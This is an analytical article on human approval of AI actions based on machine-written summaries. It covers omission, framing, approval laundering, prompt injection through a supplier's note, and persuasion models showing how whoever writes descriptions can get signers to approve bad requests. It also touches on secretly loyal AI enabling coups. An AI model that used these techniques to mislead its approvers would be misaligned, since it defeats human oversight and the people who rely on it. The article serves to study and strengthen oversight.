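# Who writes the briefing: human approval of AI actions on the basis of machine-written summaries

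## Approving an action from a description of it

Human approval is a common safeguard on AI systems that can take actions. The system pauses before it sends a file, changes a permission or passes on an order, and one or more people decide whether it may go on. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this pause the main point at which human judgement enters these systems' work.

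The AI system produces a request, which specifies the exact action and all its parameters in the form a machine would execute. A summarizer, which may be the same AI system or a second one, turns the request into a description. Signers, the people whose approval is needed before the request may run, read the description and approve or refuse. If enough of them approve, the machine executes the request. Because the signers judge only the description, the value of their approval depends on how well it matches the request.

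Signers may lack the expertise or the time to read the request itself. A change to a permission system may run to hundreds of lines of account numbers and group codes, which a senior official can rarely interpret. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that in the war with Iran the US military's Maven Smart System brought information to senior commanders for decision in minutes, a process that used to take hours or days. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported on a tool meant to go faster still. A signer with only minutes to decide will read a one-paragraph summary instead of the full request.

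Machine-written text is already common in such institutions. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, put the number of Pentagon workers using GenAI.mil, the US defence department's AI platform, at 1.5 million in June 2026. By September the figure was above 2 million, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Neither report concerns officials who approve AI actions from AI summaries, but the tools for doing so are already available to them.

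### The access-list example

Suppose an AI system manages accounts in a defence ministry and submits a request titled "routine update of the access list". Two of three officials must approve it. Under this rule, called threshold approval, a request goes ahead once k of n signers agree. If all three had to agree, the rule would be unanimity.

The update changes 400 entries. It renews 371 credentials that are about to expire and closes the accounts of 28 former staff. The remaining entry moves one regional commander from a group whose members can veto orders to a group whose members only receive them. Once the update runs, orders to that region's units take effect whether or not the commander consents.

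The loss of the veto is a material consequence, meaning an effect that would change a signer's decision if the signer knew about it. A description has fidelity when it contains nothing false and leaves out nothing material. The officials' description can fail in four ways.

The description can contain a false statement, such as "No one's authority over orders changes." This is the clumsiest way to mislead signers, because any official who opened the request and understood the last entry would catch the lie, and an investigator could prove it afterwards.

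An omission gives an official much less to disprove than a false statement does. The summary "The update renews 371 credentials and closes 28 accounts of former staff" is accurate, but it covers only 399 of the request's 400 entries. To notice the gap, an official has to know the total and add up the figures, or think to ask about permissions unprompted.

Framing keeps a fact in the description but changes how much weight readers give it. The final line might read, "One regional account moves from group B to group C, in line with the standard template." An official who happens to know what group C lacks will stop at this line. Others will probably pass over it, because the title describes the update as routine and the first 399 changes fit that description.

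The remaining failure is that the machine may run something other than what was approved. Binding is a technical guarantee that the machine executes exactly what the description covered and the signers approved. Suppose the officials approve a version of the update that leaves the veto alone, but the system then runs a later file with the same name that removes it. The commander loses the veto even though the description was accurate. Hossain and colleagues point to earlier work on "approval laundering", in which the action that a user approves differs from the one that runs. Their own design displays the tool, file and recipient as recorded by a separate monitor, and checks again if any of these change after the review. A common technique is to have signers approve a digital fingerprint of the request, so that the machine can reject any file with a different one. Binding does not prevent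 the other failures. If the description omitted the removal of the veto, binding would still ensure that the update removing it runs.

So a description can be true in every sentence and still fail, through omission or framing, or because a different action runs from the one described. It can also fail while matching the request word for word, if the request doesn't show the consequence. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an AI agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. This last request looks normal because the agent may use the tool, the auditor is an allowed recipient, and the filename is unremarkable. The problem is where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier. Similarly,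 the entry in the ministry might consist of an account number and the letter C, with the powers of group C set out in a different document. A summarizer that worked from the 400 entries alone could not report the loss of the veto, even if its makers were honest.

In a talk at a conference of the software-security organisation OWASP, Vajha (2026) listed what a user may miss when approving a clean summary: the full parameters, the source data, the permissions, the agent's earlier steps and the downstream effects. No short description can hold all of these, so someone or something has to choose what to include. Which details are material also depends on the reader. An official responsible for the budget would want different details in a three-sentence summary from one responsible for the chain of command.

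### Who controls the summarizer

Whoever makes that selection influences what the signers consent to. In the access-list case, control could lie in any of five places.

- The acting AI itself may write the description of its own request. This is the cheapest arrangement to build. Hossain and colleagues avoid it: their monitor records the calls that the agent actually issues and never reads the agent's account of them.
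- The developer of the summarizer trains it, and could train it to pass lightly over certain kinds of change. A developer who supplies both the acting AI and the summarizer has a hand at both ends of the chain.
- The agency that configures the system writes its standing instructions. "Report changes by category, in no more than three sentences" looks like good housekeeping, and it would bury the commander's entry.
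- The official who wants the action may choose the title, supply the background note and decide when the request arrives.
- An outsider may supply documents that the summarizer reads. Text in such a document can work as an instruction to the AI, an attack known as prompt injection; the supplier's note in the invoice case is an example.

An outsider can mislead several officials more easily when they all rely on the same summarizer. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about academic refereeing, where a trick that works on one human reviewer does not carry over to the next, but a trick that works on a shared AI reviewer works wherever people rely on that AI. An outsider who wanted to mislead three officials with separate staffs would have to succeed at least twice, but only once if all three used one summarizer.

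None of these parties has to intend harm. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. A summarizer told to check for expired credentials might drop the commander's entry only because its task was narrow.

Accidental and deliberate omissions look the same in a single description but follow different patterns across many requests. A ministry can estimate ordinary error by comparing a sample of old descriptions with the original requests. But someone who controls the summarizer can leave it accurate for a thousand requests and interfere with one. A good average record is therefore decent evidence that the summarizer makes few mistakes, but rather weak evidence that nobody is manipulating it. The two kinds of omission are also hard to tell apart in practice, because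 an agency that wanted an omission could give the summarizer a narrow task and call the result an oversight.

### Automation bias

Research on automation gives some reason to doubt that signers look past a misleading description. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and miss what the system does not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose definition also includes discounting contradictory information, finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. How large and persistent it is seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

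The division into two kinds of error goes back to research on cockpits. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka from the 1990s, distinguished omission errors, where people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, from commission errors, where people follow the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one of the report's experiments, 80 students performed a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events on the instruments. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who had to watch the gauges. The aid still improved performance over all 100 events. A signer with a good summarizer is in much the same position, doing better on most requests but worse on one where the summary omits a problem.

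Evidence from future officers is more encouraging, within limits. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identify aircraft, receive advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and then keep or change their answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for a comparable sample of the public. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the design could measure only commission errors, and the risk with the access-list description is an omission error. The cadets also had the aircraft in front of them, while the three officials have only the description.

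### Several signers, one description

The case for asking several officials rests partly on the worry that AI could weaken older checks on power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note that seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that replace soldiers and civil servants could remove that obstacle. These systems might be singularly loyal, openly obeying one leader, or secretly loyal, appearing to serve the institution while working for someone else. This danger depends on AI more capable than any available in April 2025, when the paper was written.

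Davidson and colleagues propose, among other remedies, a rule that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. A military could follow it by keeping the existing hierarchy, with each officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, or by letting large groups of weapons act together but requiring several people to approve their orders. Larger changes of objective would need more approvers, and a court might have a veto. Davidson and colleagues call their rules preliminary and concede that a powerful leader might strip away many of the safeguards, but they reply that some are hard to remove unilaterally and that even modest obstacles deter opportunists. The access-list update is a difficulty for this reply because it removes a safeguard of the kind they recommend, with the signatures that the rule requires.

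Those signatures protect the ministry only if each signatory has a separate chance of catching the problem. The older practice of *two-person control* makes this explicit. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as at least two authorised people watching over the material at all times, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures". An official who sees only a description that omits the veto does not meet that condition, and neither does a colleague who sees the same description.

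A second checker helps less the more its misses correlate with the first's. If two checkers each miss a fault with probability p and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². If the misses have correlation ρ, the probability is p² + ρp(1 − p), which rises linearly to p as ρ goes from 0 to 1. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses this relation for AI systems that audit one another and concludes that a perfectly correlated auditor adds nothing. With p at 0.2, two independent checkers both miss 4% of faults, two with a correlation of 0.5 miss 12%, and two perfectly correlated ones miss 20%, the same as one alone. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of checkers is worth more than two independent opinions.

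The same calculation applies to the ministry, where a bad update passes if at least two of three officials miss the problem. If each official misses it one time in five, 10.4% of bad updates pass when their errors are independent, and 20% pass when they always err together. If the description omits the veto and the officials consult nothing else, each official's chance of missing the problem, p, is close to 1, and the threshold hardly matters.

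Unlike copies of one program, officials differ from one another. One may know the commander, distrust the word "routine", or ask a clerk to open the file. Such differences help more against framing, where the fact is on the page for someone to recognise, than against omission. In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, using an aid that failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six others. Adding a second person reduced neither kind of error, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, and few officials are free of other work either. Telling participants about the two kinds of error lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds automation bias in experts and novices, and in teams as well as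 individuals. It concludes, more pessimistically, that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

Davidson and colleagues describe a version of this problem. If military officials come to depend on a single AI system for strategic advice, a person who controls that system could have every copy advise them at once to support a coup. They propose using several independent AI projects, and the equivalent for approvals would be to give each signer a separate description. That would reduce the correlation but not eliminate it, because, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes, reviewers who share no component still tend to miss the same hard cases.

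## Theory: what the writer of the descriptions can get approved

Separate descriptions guard against accidental errors that would mislead every signer, but they can make matters worse if one party writes them all and wants the request approved. Economists study such situations as persuasion, in which one side controls the information, the other decides, and each knows what the other wants. Here the writer is whoever controls the summarizer, and we assume the writer wants signers to approve every request. A request is good if a fully informed signer would approve it, and bad if she would refuse.

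### One writer and one signer

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a writer can gain anything when the reader knows the writer's motives and draws the correct conclusion from everything she reads. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By law the prosecutor must report whatever his investigation finds, but he decides what to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which tests to order and what to ask an expert.

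Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always uncovered the truth, she would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to maximise convictions.

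The same arithmetic applies to approvals. Let m be the share of requests that are good, and let t be the signer's standard, meaning that she approves a request when the probability that it is good is at least t. If approving a good request brings a gain G and approving a bad one brings a loss L, she should set t at L/(G + L). This is 0.5 when the gain and loss are equal, and 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain.

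Suppose m is below t, so the signer refuses if she learns nothing. The writer describes every good request favourably, and each bad request favourably with probability q. After a favourable description, the signer believes the request is good with probability m/(m + (1 − m)q). The writer wants q as high as possible, but the signer stops approving if this probability falls below t. Setting it equal to t gives the highest workable value, q = m/(1 − m) × (1 − t)/t. The signer then approves all the good requests and a fraction q of the bad ones, or m/t of all requests.

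No set of descriptions can get more than a share m/t of requests approved. If the signer updates correctly, her belief must average m, her starting belief, across all the descriptions she might read. If she approves a share a of requests, and her belief is at least t each time she approves, then a × t cannot exceed m, so a cannot exceed m/t.

With m at 0.3 and t at 0.5, the writer gets 60% of requests approved, as the prosecutor did, and half of those are bad. Raising t to 0.9 cuts approvals to 33%, of which a tenth are bad. The writer then gets one in 21 bad requests approved, compared with three in seven before. A stricter standard therefore protects against bad requests in this model, but the descriptions don't benefit the signer. Each time she approves, she is indifferent between approving and refusing, so on average she is no better off than if she had refused everything unread.

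An audit of her refusals would not reveal the problem either. Unfavourable descriptions go only to bad requests, so every refusal is correct.

The formula covers offices where signers start out reluctant, but in many offices they start out willing. If 95% of account updates are harmless and the standard is 0.9, a signer approves without learning anything, and the writer does best with descriptions that don't distinguish one update from another. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that, in general, a writer gains from informing a reader only if the reader would not already do what the writer wants. A routine change to an access list looks more like the case of the willing signer than like the prosecutor's.

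### Separate descriptions from the same writer

Now suppose a request needs approval from k of n signers, and each signer judges it only by a private description. The writer describes every good request favourably to all n signers. For a bad request, with probability q, the writer chooses k signers at random and gives favourable descriptions only to them, which is just enough for the request to pass.

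When a request is bad, a given signer sees a favourable description with probability q × k/n, because she is among the chosen k only some of the time. She keeps approving as long as this probability is at most m/(1 − m) × (1 − t)/t, the same limit as before. The writer can therefore set q = min(1, (n/k) × m/(1 − m) × (1 − t)/t), and the share of requests approved is m + (1 − m)q.

The factor n/k is the writer's gain from describing requests to each signer privately. At m = 0.3 and t = 0.5, each signer tolerates false favourable descriptions of up to three in seven bad requests. A false description shared with all n signers counts towards that limit for every one of them. With private descriptions, the writer can mislead only the k signers needed for approval and mislead the others about different bad requests. No other scheme does better, since a bad request needs at least k misled signers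 to be approved.

| Rule | Bad requests approved | All requests approved | Bad share of approvals | All requests approved if t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signer, or unanimity | 43% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 of 3 | 64% | 75% | 60% | 35% |
| 3 of 5 | 71% | 80% | 62.5% | 36% |
| 2 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 38% |

A single shared description would limit approvals to 60% under all of these rules. With separate descriptions from one writer, a 2-of-3 rule passes 75% and a 2-of-5 rule passes everything. Enlarging the panel while keeping a bare majority makes the problem worse, raising approvals from 75% with three signers towards 90% with a very large panel. Strict standards make the effect much smaller, as the last column shows.

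The signers would have trouble noticing the extra bad approvals. Under the 2-of-3 rule, each signer still approves 60% of requests, and half of the requests she approves are bad, the same as if she were the only signer. The extra bad approvals show up only when someone compares the three records.

This calculation is a simple case of the model in *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019), where a sender tries to get a group to adopt a product and can message each member privately. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) extends that model to elections in which a candidate needs k votes. It shows that a computer can find the best private messages quickly but that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation to the best public ones. The difficulty of public persuasion does little to protect a ministry with three signers, because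 both problems are probably easy with so few people.

When voters want different things, private messages can win every time in a case where no public message ever would. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters and a candidate who needs four votes. The candidate holds one of three equally likely positions. Each position pleases a different pair of voters, and the seventh voter likes the candidate regardless. The first six each need to be two-thirds sure that the candidate holds the position they like. A public message can't win because it would have to make two pairs two-thirds sure of different positions at once. With private messages, the sender always wins by recommending the candidate to the three voters who benefit and to one of the other four, drawn at random. Any of the first six who receives a recommendation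 is then exactly two-thirds sure, and votes for the candidate.

Private schemes can fail if signers talk to each other. In the 2-of-3 case, good requests never come with an unfavourable description, so an official who shows a colleague an unfavourable one reveals that the request is bad. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives an example with a seller and three buyers, one of them very sceptical. If the sceptic passes on her message, the seller's expected profit from a bad product drops from about 0.9 to about 0.002. The seller can raise it to about 0.22 by sending unfavourable messages about good products at random, so that a leaked one no longer proves the product is bad. Comparing descriptions is therefore a strong check on the writer, but a weaker one if the writer has planned for it.

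### Signers who think about each other's votes

So far each signer has ignored what the others' votes imply about the request. Under the 2-of-3 rule, a signer who has read a favourable description changes the outcome only if exactly one of her two colleagues approves. Both colleagues approve a good request, so her vote makes no difference, but exactly one approves a bad request that the writer is trying to pass. Her vote therefore matters only when the request is bad, so she ought to refuse.

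In *Persuading Strategic Voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020) found that, in the general problem, a sender gains from private messages if each voter follows their own message, but under the sender's best scheme it is in no voter's interest to do so.

*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) shows that even sophisticated signers may fail to stop the writer under any rule short of unanimity. In its model, the writer commits in advance to a policy for informing the signers, and each signer reasons correctly about what her colleagues' approvals would mean. If the writer can tailor each signer's evidence to the situations of all the signers, approval under such a rule is certain.

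The trick is to change what a split vote means. Suppose the writer gives all three signers favourable descriptions nearly always, whether the request is good or bad. On 1% of good requests, and on only 0.01% of bad ones, just two signers get a favourable description. A signer who reads one knows that her vote matters only in these split cases. With m at 0.3, about 98% of the split cases are good requests, so she approves. Her colleagues reason the same way, and almost every request passes. (The writer also needs a few bad requests on which only one signer gets a favourable description, so that the unfavourable ones remain believable.)

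Three busy officials probably wouldn't reason from an event that happens once in a few hundred requests, but the same result can come about more crudely. The later version of Kerman, Herings and Karos's paper, *Persuading sincere and strategic voters*, notes that the sender's best equilibrium has everyone voting in favour whatever their message says. It calls this equilibrium unappealing and sets it aside. With three signers, if two always approve, the third changes nothing by objecting and so has no reason to think hard. Officials can fall into this pattern without knowing any of the theory.

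Requiring unanimity prevents this. Each vote then matters only if everyone else approves, so the writer has no split cases to exploit. When all the signers' interests coincide, so that a request is good for all or bad for all, Bardhi and Guo find that the writer does as well as against the most demanding signer alone. Three signers with standards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would approve 33% of requests at m = 0.3, the same as a single signer with a standard of 0.9. The two lenient signers gain from having a strict colleague. Under unanimity, the result is also the same whether descriptions are private or public and whether the signers vote at once or in turn, and an extra signer never helps the writer. Bardhi and Guo see their results as an argument for unanimity where a sender talks to voters privately and can present evidence on every aspect of a project.

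Signers' interests often coincide only in part, as when one official answers for the budget and another for the chain of command. For this case, Bardhi and Guo study a writer who can base each signer's evidence only on how the request affects that signer. In one example, a project benefits all three signers 24% of the time, none of them 72% of the time, and only some of them 4% of the time. Their standards are all high, at about 96.9%, 96.8% and 96%. When the project is bad for the strictest signer, the writer recommends it to her only 0.3% of the time. The corresponding figures are 52% for the middle signer and 100% for the most lenient.

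The most lenient voter learns nothing from her own evidence. She approves because the others' approval is favorable evidence, and Bardhi and Guo call voters like her rubber-stampers. They call the strictest voter an information guard. The writer tells her more than is needed to win her vote, because approval from someone so well informed persuades the other two to approve. If the voters' standards were slightly different, the writer would never mislead her.

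The guard can reassure a ministry only if everyone knows how the writer treats her. Bardhi and Guo show that if each signer can see only the policy applied to herself, the writer is no longer fully honest with the guard, because the writer has an incentive to get her to approve an occasional bad request. Restricting the evidence still helps when approval need not be unanimous. If the writer can tell each signer only about her own concerns, the writer cannot guarantee approval, and every signer does better than when the writer can mix all their concerns together.

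### When reading the request takes effort

Officials can sometimes open the original request, but the effort of studying it stops them. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus building*, include this effort in their model. A sponsor wants a committee to approve a project and decides which members receive a full report. A member who studies the report pays a cost c and learns exactly whether she would gain G or lose L. If we treat the writer of the description as the sponsor and the original request as the report, the model describes an approval in which a signer can read the request itself.

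Let p be the probability that a signer benefits. Reading the request and approving only if it is good for her is worth pG − c. Approving unread is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and refusing is worth nothing. Comparing these gives three thresholds:

- Above c/G, reading beats refusing unread.
- Above L/(G + L), approving unread beats refusing unread.
- Above 1 − c/L, approving unread beats reading.

If G = L = 1 and c = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A signer whose chance of benefiting is below 0.2 refuses without reading the request, and one whose chance is above 0.8 approves without reading it. Between 0.2 and 0.5, she reads the request if she can and refuses if she can't. Between 0.5 and 0.8, she also reads it if she can, but approves if she can't. The writer has a clear incentive to withhold the request from a signer in this last range. At p = 0.6, she expects to gain 0.4 if she reads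 it and 0.2 if she doesn't, so withholding it halves her expected gain.

Now suppose two officials must both approve. The budget officer benefits from 30% of such requests and the operations officer from 18%, and 16% benefit both. On her own, the operations officer would refuse every request, even if someone gave her the full version, because her 18% is below the threshold for reading.

The budget officer is willing to read the request because it has a 30% chance of being good for her. If she reads and approves it, the operations officer learns that it is good for the budget officer. The chance that it is also good for the operations officer then rises from 18% to 0.16/0.3, or 53%. This is above 50%, so she signs without reading. The writer gets 30% of requests approved instead of none. Of every 30 approved requests, 14 harm the operations officer, though she still comes out very slightly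 ahead on average. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

The cascade depends on how the two officers' interests overlap. If their interests were independent, the operations officer would learn nothing from the budget officer's approval. The budget officer must also have some doubts of her own. If she had expected to benefit 85% of the time, she would have approved without reading, and the operations officer would have learned nothing from her signature. An enthusiastic colleague can therefore be useless to the writer.

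An additional veto can therefore help the writer, which conflicts with Bardhi and Guo's finding that more voters only hurt. The results differ because Bardhi and Guo's model assumes that signers can take in information without effort, and that the writer can make it as precise or vague as needed. In Caillaud and Tirole's model, reading takes effort, and a sceptic may refuse to look until a colleague has looked first. Suppose half of all potential signers are like the budget officer, half are like the operations officer, and any pair with one of each would behave as these two did. A randomly chosen signer would approve 15% of requests, and a randomly chosen pair 22.5%.

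The writer can get even more requests approved by keeping signers unsure who has read what. Suppose each of two officers benefits from 40% of requests, and when one benefits, the other does too 75% of the time. With the costs above, neither would approve unread on her own. If the writer asked one officer to read and let the other know, 40% of requests would be approved. The second officer would then be more than willing to sign, so the writer can get some requests approved with neither officer reading them. In a third of cases the writer asks the first officer to read, in another third the second, and in the rest neither. An officer who isn't asked knows there is an even chance that her colleague was, which is just enough for her to sign. The writer now gets 60% of requests approved, more than half of them unread.

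Caillaud and Tirole call this constructive ambiguity. The two officers can defeat it simply by telling each other before the vote whether they have been asked to read. A cascade with a known reader still works if they talk, because the officer who signs without reading has already taken her colleague's approval into account.

### What silence tells a reader

Omission seems easier to defend against, at least in theory. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who cannot lie but can stay silent. To apply this to approvals, suppose every update to an access list affects who can veto orders, the effect is graded from harmless to severe, and the writer can state the grade or leave it out. A writer with a harmless update will say so. Signers who see no grade can then rule out harmless updates and assume the average of the remaining grades. A minor effect is better than that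 average, so a writer with a minor effect has a reason to disclose it too. The argument repeats, grade by grade, until only writers with the most severe effects stay silent. A sceptical signer therefore treats a missing grade as the most severe one, and the writer gains nothing by omitting it.

This requires the signer to know that the writer has the fact and could have stated it. An official who has never connected permission updates with vetoes won't be suspicious when the description of an update doesn't mention vetoes.

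*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player then guessed it. Guessers earned more for accuracy, and the informed players earned more when the guess was high. Players with high numbers mostly reported them, and players with low numbers often kept quiet. The theory predicts that guessers will treat silence as a sign of the lowest number, but many guessed too high, so players with low numbers earned more by staying silent. Guessers did better when they repeatedly saw the true number afterwards. Signers may seldom get that feedback if the consequences of an update take months to appear.

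The setting was about as favourable to the reader as possible, with one number, a known range and an obvious motive. A real request has many attributes, and the writer may also choose which analyses to run. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) models a sender who runs tests in private and then discloses only the results that suit the sender. The sender cannot forge a result, but the reader doesn't know how many tests the sender ran.

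In their example, half of all products are good, and a buyer needs to be 75% sure a product is good before she adopts it. The sender can run a random number of tests, at least one and two on average. The sender uses a test that every good product passes and a bad one passes 20% of the time, repeats it as often as possible, and shows the buyer a single pass if there is one. With the repeats, a third of bad products pass at least once. The buyer knows this and allows for it, so a pass leaves her exactly 75% sure, and she adopts. The sender gets two-thirds of products adopted, which equals m/t here and is the most that a sender with full commitment power could achieve.

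Milgrom's argument doesn't apply here because the buyer can't tell a sender who is hiding failures from one who ran a single test. Arieli and Stewart prove the result quite generally, provided that the sender can always run at least one test and that the reader has a response bad enough for the sender to deter other disclosures. They also cite related work in which a sender sometimes falls short of the full amount under a stricter definition of equilibrium. A summarizer that can produce 20 drafts of a description in a minute could easily use this strategy.

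### If the writer can change the policy, or signers misjudge it

Most of these results assume that the writer follows a fixed policy and that the signers know it. This suits an AI summarizer better than a human aide, because a program with fixed training and instructions treats each request by the same rule, which a ministry can test. Kamenica and Gentzkow give similar examples, such as clinical trials whose designs researchers must register before the trials begin. But whoever controls the summarizer may be able to make an exception for one request.

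The freedom to always substitute a favourable description usually weakens the writer, because signers then learn nothing from favourable descriptions, and those who start out reluctant will refuse everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their m/t is a ceiling regardless of how far the writer can commit, as long as the signer updates correctly.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who commissions a report and has some chance of being able to alter it. The paper finds that a small increase in that chance can cause a sudden drop in what the sender obtains, and that the reader may benefit. At m = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the drop occurs when the chance of tampering passes three in seven. Below that point, the writer can compensate by having the untampered reports mislead less often, and still gets 60% approved. Above it, a favourable description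 is not credible even if every untampered report is honest, so approvals fall to zero.

Without commitment, private descriptions also lose their advantage. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) models a chair who investigates a project, decides whether to propose it, and then sends unverifiable messages to members whose votes she needs. When she writes to each member privately, she always sends whatever is most likely to win that member's vote. The members know this, so they learn only that she has proposed the project. A public message can achieve anything that private messages can.

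When payoffs in their model are linear, a public message is strictly better for the writer only if two members each share some interests with her but are in conflict with each other. She can earn one member's trust by siding with that member openly, but not privately, because she might be promising the same to both. So the warning about separate descriptions applies when the writer's policy is stable or signers believe it is.

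Signers' beliefs matter even more than the writer's abilities, because the ceiling of m/t no longer holds when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose a signer with a standard of 0.9 thinks that only 4% of bad requests come with favourable descriptions. She approves every request described favourably, because she calculates that it is 91% likely to be good. If the writer in fact describes every request favourably, she approves them all, though 70% are bad, and continues until something makes her revise the 4%. Overestimating the figure also leads to mistakes. If she thinks it is 6%, a favourable description leaves her only 88% sure, so she refuses every request, including the good ones, even if the summarizer misdescribes only one bad request in a hundred. The cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested were closer to this second mistake than to the first.

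## Measurements: what machine-written summaries change or leave out

How suspicious a signer should be depends on how often descriptions mislead, which researchers have begun to measure. Most studies test summaries of documents, such as research papers and patient records. A few recent ones are closer to the signer's situation because they test an AI system's description of its own work.

### Precision and recall

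Falsehoods and omissions need separate tests. To look for falsehoods, researchers split a summary into single claims and check each against the source. The share of claims the source supports is the summary's precision. To look for omissions, they list the key facts in the source and check which appear in the summary. The share of those facts that appears is the summary's recall.

For example, the summary "The update renews 371 credentials and closes 28 accounts of former staff" makes two claims, both true, so its precision is 100%. If the checker's list has four key facts: the renewals, the closures, the commander's move to another group, and the resulting loss of the veto, the summary contains two of them, so its recall is 50%.

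The recall score depends heavily on who draws up the list. A checker who counted entries would find 399 of 400 in the summary, a score of 99.75%. One who gave each fact about the commander ten times the weight of a clerical fact would score it 2 out of 22, or 9%. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes weights of this kind and notes that traditional factuality scores measure only precision and so ignore missed facts. A weighted score comes closest to what a signer needs, but only a checker who already knows that the veto matters can set the weights.

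Precision also misses framing because it checks claims one at a time. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had AI systems select and order truthful posts about six news events to hint at a rumour without stating it. One set of posts placed a police officer at the start of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. An AI model that read them concluded that he was the first victim, though no post stated this. Every post would pass a precision test, but across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models that read such posts accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. The readers were AI models, so the result doesn't show how officials would respond. But a summarizer often reads background documents too, and it could turn an outsider's hint into a plain statement in the description.

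Omissions are hard to detect automatically, even when the method is given the fact to look for. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one containing a particular fact and the other omitting it, and tested how well several methods could tell them apart. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The best existing method they tried, which compared each summary with the fact, scored 0.64. Repeatedly asking an AI model whether the summary had omitted anything scored 0.55.

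Their own method changes the fact in the source, for instance from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should drop noticeably if the summary states the fact and hardly change if it omits it. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 with four different models, but only about 0.6 after correcting for harmless rewording. All of the models were small, and a frontier model would probably do better. But someone still has to choose which fact to test, which is most of the problem in the access-list case.

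### Research papers and medical notes

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions that were broader in the summary. A summary might drop the number or group that a finding applied to, change the finding from the past tense to the present, or turn it into a recommendation. For example, "The drug helped 60 of 100 patients" might become "The drug helps patients".

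Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. The table gives the percentage of summaries of those abstracts that contained one, for each of three instructions.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
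| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Telling a model to be accurate made its summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the Claude models did well throughout. For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the machine summaries with ones that experts had written for physicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries.

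Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original texts and did not check whether the broader conclusions were true, so some of these changes may be harmless. Such changes are less likely to be harmless in a request for action. For example, if a request lets a system close accounts "with the duty officer's consent", a description that omits those words leaves out the safeguard.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring material consequences. An AI model wrote 450 notes from transcripts of medical consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. They marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is close to asking whether it would change a signer's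 decision.

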